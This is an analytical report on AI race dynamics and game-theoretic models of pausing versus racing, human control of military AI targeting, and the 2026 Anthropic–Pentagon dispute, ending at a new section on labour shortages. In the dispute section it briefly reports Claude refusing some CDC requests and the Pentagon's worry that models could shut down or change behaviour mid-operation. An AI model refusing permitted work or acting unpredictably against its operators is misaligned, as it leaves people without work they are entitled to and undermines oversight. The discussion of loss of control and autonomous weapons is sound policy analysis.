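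In this model, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and one that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Without that knowledge, a team has less to gain from cutting precautions. AI companies in 2026 are closest to the bottom row, because anyone can compare their released models on public benchmarks.

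Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors, using a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose more than they gain by achieving AGI. Racing can still make sense for each firm, because the others would keep racing if it dropped out alone.

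### The choice between pausing and racing

Armstrong's teams can take any amount of care, but a government deciding about superintelligence may face a cruder choice. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose whether to pause or race. Four variables determine what they do:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, if the loser does just as well, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
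- The cost of lost control compares the harm of a disaster with the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty determines how often the less capable state wins anyway.

A state that pauses creates no risk. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, and in return its capability rises by 0.15 compared with a rival that pauses.

Roussel and colleagues look for stable outcomes, in which neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. They name four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, so each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do.

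The formulas in the paper's appendix show which world results from a given gap and cost. In this table, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale).

| Cost of lost control | No gap | Gap of 0.13 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Subversion |
| 3 | Trust | Preemption | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

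Roussel and colleagues conclude that Preemption dominates near parity, where cutting corners is most tempting. Their formulas suggest that the worst position is a small lead rather than an exact tie. With a gap of 0.13, the frontrunner has a 79% chance of winning if both states pause, but the laggard has a 55% chance if it alone races. The laggard therefore has much to gain by racing, which gives the frontrunner a strong reason to race too. Both keep racing until the harm from losing control reaches about 3.1, compared with about 1.6 when they are level.

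A large gap lowers the chance of disaster, although the laggard still races. When both states race, the chance of disaster is 15% whoever wins. With a gap of 0.3 and a cost of 3, only the laggard races. It wins 18% of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 3% (15% of 18%).

A joint pause is also easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. For two equal states, reducing that advantage from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the cost at which a pause becomes stable, from 1.6 to 0.8. How hard it would be to stop the race therefore depends partly on whether superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, which is disputed.

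Some of the model's assumptions are weak. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Those surveys do not measure how much danger a race adds. The model also uses the 15% for both the risk of racing and the speed gained by racing. If both were 5%, a joint pause between two equal states would become stable only when the harm from losing control reached 2.9.

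In this model, a state that pauses can still win, because if both pause, one of them eventually gets superintelligence safely and enjoys the advantage. That describes careful development better than a lasting ban, under which nobody would win. The model therefore gives only limited support to a moratorium, which one of its authors, Anthony Aguirre, campaigns for.

### When a disaster costs more than losing

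People who think a race is inevitable often compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather pause if it could be confident that the other would pause too.

Which description fits depends largely on how bad a disaster would be. Armstrong's model already allows a disaster to do more harm than winning does good, because enmity in the model measures the harm of losing as a fraction of the harm of a disaster. Roussel and colleagues make the same allowance for lost control, but present it as a departure from Armstrong's model. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −4. Compared with winning, losing is worse by 1 and a disaster is worse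 by 5, so the team's enmity is 0.2. A leader with a lead of 0.2 then takes complete precautions. If a disaster were no worse than losing, enmity would be 1 and the chance of disaster with the same lead would be 80%.

In both models, therefore, a worse disaster makes rivals more careful. The models differ because Armstrong's teams can add precautions gradually, while Roussel's states must either pause completely or race. For two equal states in the table above, a joint pause is stable once the harm from losing control exceeds 1.6, but a joint race also remains stable until that harm reaches 8.9. Between those figures, both governments could fear superintelligence and prefer a joint pause, yet still race because each expects the other to race.

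In that range, persuading governments that superintelligence is dangerous would not be enough to stop them. They would also need a reason to believe that their rival had stopped. In January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if others were pausing too, which is what one would expect in a trust dilemma. His statement is only weak evidence of one, though, because a speaker who expects the others to refuse can make the same offer without expecting to have to pause.

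In practice, leaders' decisions depend on how much harm they expect. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders now expect more, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023, but accept that there is little room for a moratorium at present. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials in a race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In that case, the 15% in the model would not deter them.

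### Rivals that can watch and respond

In the models of Armstrong and Roussel, everyone chooses once, but real companies can watch one another and change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that earn more as their own technology advances and less as their rival's does. The further the leader's technology advances, the greater the danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm decides when to stop advancing its technology for good.

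If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends before the danger grows too large, because beyond a certain point a firm that stops can count on its rival to stop as well. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain. Every stable outcome also ends in disaster when each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a "crazy type" that will never stop.

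Faster news of a rival's decision does not always help, because a firm that would learn of it quickly may try to finish ahead by waiting for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, this temptation can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have been stable.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady speed. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and a leading firm pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pausing are both stable. This matches the sequence in Roussel's model for equal states, from Preemption through Trust to Safe Harmony, so the result does not depend on the assumption that everyone chooses only once.

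The effect of information about rivals depends on how firms can respond to it. In Armstrong's model, a team that learns of a close rival can only respond by taking fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also respond to a rival's restraint with their own, but only if they can see it. If firms can hide new models until release, one that breaks a pause can build a larger lead before others respond, which makes the pause harder to sustain.

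*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI companies. It models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three kept to the research limit that was best for them as a group, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

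In Gan's model, laboratories race because they are competing for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. The competition for leadership explains about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, or 44% if that chance is 25%. Both figures are averages, because the result depends on which reason Gan removes first.

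The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories put half of their computing power into research. The model calculates how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but it cannot show that competition is that strong, so its results are not a forecast.

Gan finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Caution by one country alone could even backfire. In the two-country model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), limits on the leading country make it less likely to cause a catastrophe, but they raise the worldwide chance of one if the follower keeps racing.

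In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Knowing that a rival is close, without getting its findings, does not slow them. Real open-source releases fall between the two, since companies publish late and keep some research private. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. It does not slow the race in Gan's model, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster.

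### An experiment with paid participants

Most of these models assume that rivals calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both participants chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5 steps.

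Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. In each round, players earned 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

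Only the winner then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. Their chance of losing it was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. For example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time in the 60% version had a 30% risk. Players could see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

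The table shows average earnings in points for players who never change their approach, followed by what participants did after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one | Actual share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

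When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe play is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who had to choose one approach for the whole race would do best to match the rival, as in Roussel's Trust world. But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which adds a temptation to take risks. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win, and it carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum is 90%.

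Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. The share of unsafe moves was the same whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although they had expected people to play more safely at 90%. A person's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, did not predict unsafe play, although they had expected it to.

The researchers added the 10% version later. People played unsafe somewhat more often in this version, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the main regressions, which covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. The groups also differed in other ways; for example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

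After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players whose own last move had been safe had almost twice the odds of playing unsafe next if their rival had just played unsafe. People who started with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later. In another regression, of the type the researchers had preregistered, the odds were only about a third higher after a rival's unsafe move, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and those differences between pairs may explain part of the apparent response to the rival.

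The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, the odds of an unsafe move rose with each step a player was behind, but this was statistically significant only after the researchers also accounted for the player's first move. When a player's last move had been unsafe, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to play unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and do not show that one move caused the next.

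### What such an experiment can show about states

The experiment shows that people can react more to a rival than to the size of a danger. If officials behaved the same way, warnings about superintelligence might do less to slow a race than seeing a rival slow down. This is a reason to doubt models in which governments reliably take more care when a disaster would be worse.

But a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, so a player could be safe by losing. In most of the models, a disaster harms everyone, including those who took every precaution. People might be more careful if their recklessness could ruin someone else, or less careful if they expected a rival to ruin them anyway.

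Governments also decide differently from someone playing for £2. They have advisers, months to think and ways to talk to each other, which the participants lacked. They also face voters, generals and companies that want different things. A minister who falls behind a rival may lose office, which is a much larger loss than £2. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters most.

Replacing the participants with AI systems would not solve the problem. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same game and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did.

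### What experts expect

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI over the following five years. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers.

"Competitive dynamics" was among the most severe risks. It averaged 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts saw a 16.6% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. With practical and affordable countermeasures, the estimate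 fell to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk.

The fall suggests these experts do not think a harmful race is inevitable. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the countermeasures, so one expert may have imagined company safety rules and another a treaty with China. The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, and people who specialise in a danger may overestimate it. Most of the whole panel (79%) came from Europe or North America.

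The study also cannot settle whether a race makes developers careless, because its definition of competitive dynamics already described a race as "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts had read that definition when they estimated how much harm such a race would do.

### Evidence that could decide between the models

The best evidence would come from inside AI companies. If Armstrong's model is right, we would expect a company to shorten its safety tests when it learns that a rival is close, and lengthen them when its lead grows. Researchers could check this if companies recorded how long each test was due to take, how long it took, and what managers knew about their rivals at the time. Release dates alone would not be enough, since a company might release a system quickly after tests that found nothing wrong.

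The same records would show how much time precautions take. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, a third of the American lead over China at the end of the year. At least some precautions therefore cause long delays. If others turned out to add only a few days, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their offices, which may soon provide a test of the disagreement about information. The result would favour Fudenberg and Koh if each company took longer over safety after learning more about the other's unreleased models, and Armstrong if each hurried after learning that its rival was close. The test would have to distinguish news that a rival has paused from news that it has nearly caught up, because the two could have opposite effects.

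To tell a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, researchers would need to see what a company does when it is sure its rivals have stopped. A company in a trust dilemma would stop too, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would carry on and take the lead. The pauses of summer 2026 do not show which dilemma companies face, because OpenAI and Anthropic each had failures of their own to repair.

In the meantime, better experiments could give one player a head start at random, which would show whether falling behind causes recklessness or merely accompanies it. They could also make a disaster wipe out both players' earnings, and let players in some pairs see at once when their rival stops while those in other pairs find out several rounds later.

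## Whether keeping people in military decisions costs an advantage

Requiring human approval puts armed forces at a much greater disadvantage in some military decisions than in others. They have an obvious reason to drop approval when it slows them down, because an army that fires second may be destroyed before it can fire. A ship might be lost if a sailor had to approve every shot at an incoming missile, but having an analyst check a list of targets the day before an attack may cause no delay.

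### Where a person approves a strike

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find a possible target, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to attack it, engage it and assess the result. Human approval comes mainly in the fourth step. Staff confirm what the target is, estimate the harm to civilians, check the attack against the law of war and choose a weapon, and then a commander approves or refuses. An operator can sometimes still call the attack off during the fifth step.

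AI shortens the first three steps because software can search hours of drone video in minutes. Approval then takes a larger share of the total time, as Amdahl's law predicts.

A rocket launcher might fire and drive away 12 minutes later. If finding and tracking it takes three minutes, a person's approval of the attack takes five and the missile's flight takes six, the missile arrives two minutes late. Without approval, it would arrive after nine minutes and hit. Approval changes the outcome only if the launcher stays for between nine and 14 minutes. If it leaves sooner, the attack fails either way, and if it stays longer, the attack succeeds either way. The army could also keep approval but shorten it to perhaps two minutes by having a lawyer already on duty and agreeing rules in advance, and the missile would then arrive in time.

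A drone can lose its video and control signal to jamming, or when it dives behind a hill or a building. Its operator can then neither approve an attack nor stop one, however much time there is. The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012, listed degraded communications among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted.

### Four kinds of decision

| Decision | Time available | Where people can exercise control | Effect of losing communications |
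|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds to minutes | Setting in advance when and where the system may fire, then supervising it | Often small, because the crew is close by |
| A drone's final approach | Seconds | Choosing the target before the dive | The drone misses or finishes the attack alone |
| Target lists | Hours to weeks | Checking each person or building | Small, because staff work at a headquarters |
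| Nuclear command | Minutes at worst | Judging whether a warning is real and whether to respond | Leaders may be unable to give or cancel orders |

Armed forces stopped requiring a person to approve every shot in missile defence decades ago. A missile that flies at 900 metres a second and comes into view 27 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. Ships have carried guns that can fire automatically at such missiles since about 1980. The crew decides when to switch the guns to automatic and can switch them off, a form of supervision known as being "on the loop".

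In nuclear command, a state gives up little by keeping people in the decision, even when time is short. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. An automatic response could have started a nuclear war by mistake. A state with missiles hidden on submarines also gains little by answering within minutes, since it can still retaliate after an attack.

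### What armies have done in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Ukraine provides the best evidence on jamming. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that software that guides drones on their final approach raised their success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Typically, a pilot picks the target and the drone keeps following it after the signal drops. Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot block, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Neither method requires a machine to choose whom to attack.

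Ukraine divided the work between operators and drones in a similar way in Operation Spiderweb, which struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal.

Reports of weapons that select their own targets are harder to confirm. The V2U drone, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, but this account comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Some analysts believe that Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously.

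In Gaza, the Israeli military has confirmed using a system called the Gospel to help produce targets quickly. Its use of a second system, Lavender, is disputed. In April 2024, +972 Magazine cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew that about 10% of these identifications were wrong, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, a person approved every strike but exercised very little control.

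Fox News reported that the American military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 war with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions. The claim about human decisions is the military's own, and it would be true whether an officer studied each target for an hour or for 20 seconds.

### Whether people notice a machine's mistakes

Requiring human approval is worth losing some advantage only if people catch the machine's errors. Psychologists call the habit of trusting a machine too readily automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, and some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid.

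*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested the bias in a military setting by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected how much they relied on the advice.

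These results suggest that a short course on AI could make an operator worse at catching an AI system's mistakes. But the participants were members of the public who had nothing at stake, while soldiers train for months on the systems they use.

To make the stakes feel real, a later experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of drone strikes. Participants then saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, said which label one of them had carried, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. Taking advice was reasonable on such a hard task, but participants had no evidence that the robot was good at it.

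Similar mistakes have killed people in war. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system ran largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust its software. People can also make mistakes when the software is correct. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's computer had correctly shown the plane climbing.

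### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012, and its latest public version is from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

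The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. As a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023), it does not ban any particular weapon either. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists the main requirements:

- Designers must make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.
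- People who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.
- The weapons must have proved reliable and effective under realistic conditions.
- Systems that use AI must comply with the department's ethical principles for AI.

Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. The directive exempts some systems, such as supervised defences against sudden attacks on ships and bases, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

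The United States said in 2016 that the "appropriate" level of human judgement was deliberately flexible because it depends on the weapon and its surroundings. A ship's defences do need different rules from a drone over a city. But such a flexible standard is difficult to violate, and outsiders cannot see how strictly the Pentagon applies it.

The definitions have gaps too. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether drones that then hunt the tanks down one by one are still attacking the group a person selected or are choosing targets themselves. It also deals mainly with weapons, although much of the AI in modern targeting is software that recommends targets to the people who fire the weapons.

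Some weapons can do more on their own than official policy allows. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each strike. An army could quickly remove that safeguard by changing its procedures if a rival seemed to gain from doing without it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American military leaders think the United States may have to develop weapons that attack without human approval if its competitors do.

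### The revision that Trump ordered

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and requires a review every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the memorandum also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements.

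Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that after an accident in an allied country, the United States might lose its bases there or the right to fly over it. Enemies would then have a reason to cause such accidents by tricking weapons the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Gallego asked Hegseth to explain by June 26 how the new directive would prevent this, whether allies knew which autonomous weapons were on their territory, and who would work on preventing civilian harm.

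The 90 days ended on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will keep the phrase about human judgement, narrow the definition of a target group or shorten the reviews. The 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy, though the department may have changed its practice without announcing it.

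The Pentagon is reorganising to use many more drones. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. A November 30 memo sets targets of January 7 for sending Trump a nominee to lead the command and October 1, 2027, for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

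The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange" by destroying expensive enemy weapons with inexpensive ones. This does not require machines to choose targets, but if each drone needs its own pilot, the number of pilots limits how many an army can fly at once. That gives commanders a reason to let one person supervise many drones.

### What Chinese military writers expect

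In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania found that some Chinese strategists also expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow, which would force people to leave many decisions to machines.

Other Chinese writers are more cautious. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI in 2024. Their authors worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust, and some feared that AI would make a crisis escalate out of control. A 2025 commentary in the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, argued that AI cannot take responsibility for its actions and should carry out plans that people make.

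The Chinese Communist Party has reasons both to keep control of military decisions and to automate them. It insists on commanding the army and would not want weapons that might ignore an order. But it has complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, so software that advises them, or decides for them, would be attractive.

Articles like these show what officers discuss but do not bind anyone. China has not published a detailed counterpart to Directive 3000.09, and Trump and Xi's understanding in November that humans must stay involved in military decisions does not define involvement. An American planner who reads about combat too fast for people may therefore assume that China will take people out of these decisions, and a Chinese planner who reads NSPM-11 may assume the same about the United States.

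### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In 2026 the American government and one of its AI suppliers fought in court over who may limit the military's use of AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute began.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic let them use Claude for work such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

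In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

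Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a security risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon. The Pentagon and Anthropic kept negotiating. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the Pentagon official Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

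Michael had argued in a four-page memo justifying the designation that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record link that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

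### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. By then the government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that the law at issue in California covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, not a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

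The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a 2–1 decision on September 25, under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both sides at length. The majority held that the law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, whatever their motives. Anthropic cannot switch off a model it has delivered, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

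Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and sabotage, not honest refusal. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. By September, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

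### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the country fights, since voters cannot remove Amodei and a commander in battle cannot wait for a supplier's permission. Michael recalled Anthropic saying in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The appeals court majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. In a milder case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the military used a different version.

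Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. It argued that a developer knows best where its model fails, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. It also argued that the people who wrote surveillance laws did not anticipate how much more AI could do with information about Americans. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two could not agree.

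The Pentagon is right that a company should not supervise military operations, but Anthropic's two limits were not supervision. They were known in advance, like a manufacturer's warning that an aircraft cannot fly safely above a certain altitude. The Pentagon could have bought another product, and eventually did.

"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, but no American statute generally requires a person to approve each strike. The main limits on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself, and Trump ordered it to do so just over three months after the dispute peaked. NSPM-11 also bars suppliers from disabling models without the government's approval, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). That gives the state more control over its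 suppliers but does not help an operator understand or correct the model.

Anthropic's refusal probably did little to limit the armed forces, since OpenAI and Google supplied them instead. Congress would have to set any limit that applied to every supplier. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

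### When control adds strength

Human control can make an army stronger. It can prevent mistakes that kill allies or waste ammunition. Governments are more likely to host foreign weapons if they trust that people control them. Leaders can observe a ceasefire or avoid escalating a crisis only if their forces stop when ordered. An enemy who learns how a machine recognises targets can fool every copy of it with the same decoy, but may not fool the people watching.

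Approval brings these benefits only if the person has the time and information to disagree. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 names finishes in less than six hours but would miss most errors. Spending ten minutes on each takes 167 hours, which is one day's work for 21 analysts. If 10% of the names are wrong, as the Israeli officers said of Lavender, those analysts could prevent up to 100 attacks on the wrong person. An army running an air campaign can afford that many analysts, so the argument that human review is too slow is weak for target lists.

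The argument that human control costs an advantage is strong in missile defence, where nobody seriously proposes that a person approve every shot, and in the last seconds of a drone's flight. But in both cases people can make the important choice earlier, by deciding where a system may fire or which vehicle a drone should follow. The large gains in Ukraine came from automation of this kind.

The hardest case for human control is a weapon that must search for moving targets where no signal can reach it. A side that requires a person to select each target will miss some launchers and tanks that a rival's autonomous weapons would hit. How much that matters depends on how often those weapons would instead hit decoys, buses or their own side's vehicles. Armed forces do not publish these error rates, but they could measure them in exercises by sending the same drones against a mix of real targets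 and decoys, with and without a person choosing the targets.

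## Whether labour shortages push automation beyond human supervision

An army needs enough people to keep its weapons under human control, and several countries that rely heavily on automation are running short of people. Some observers therefore expect these countries to gradually lose control of their automated systems, even if nobody is careless. They argue that ageing countries cannot staff their factories, care homes and armies, so they automate to keep up with their rivals, but then lack the people to supervise the new systems. Economists have good evidence that labour shortages speed up automation, but there is much less evidence that shortages also weaken supervision.

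### Why scarce workers make robots pay

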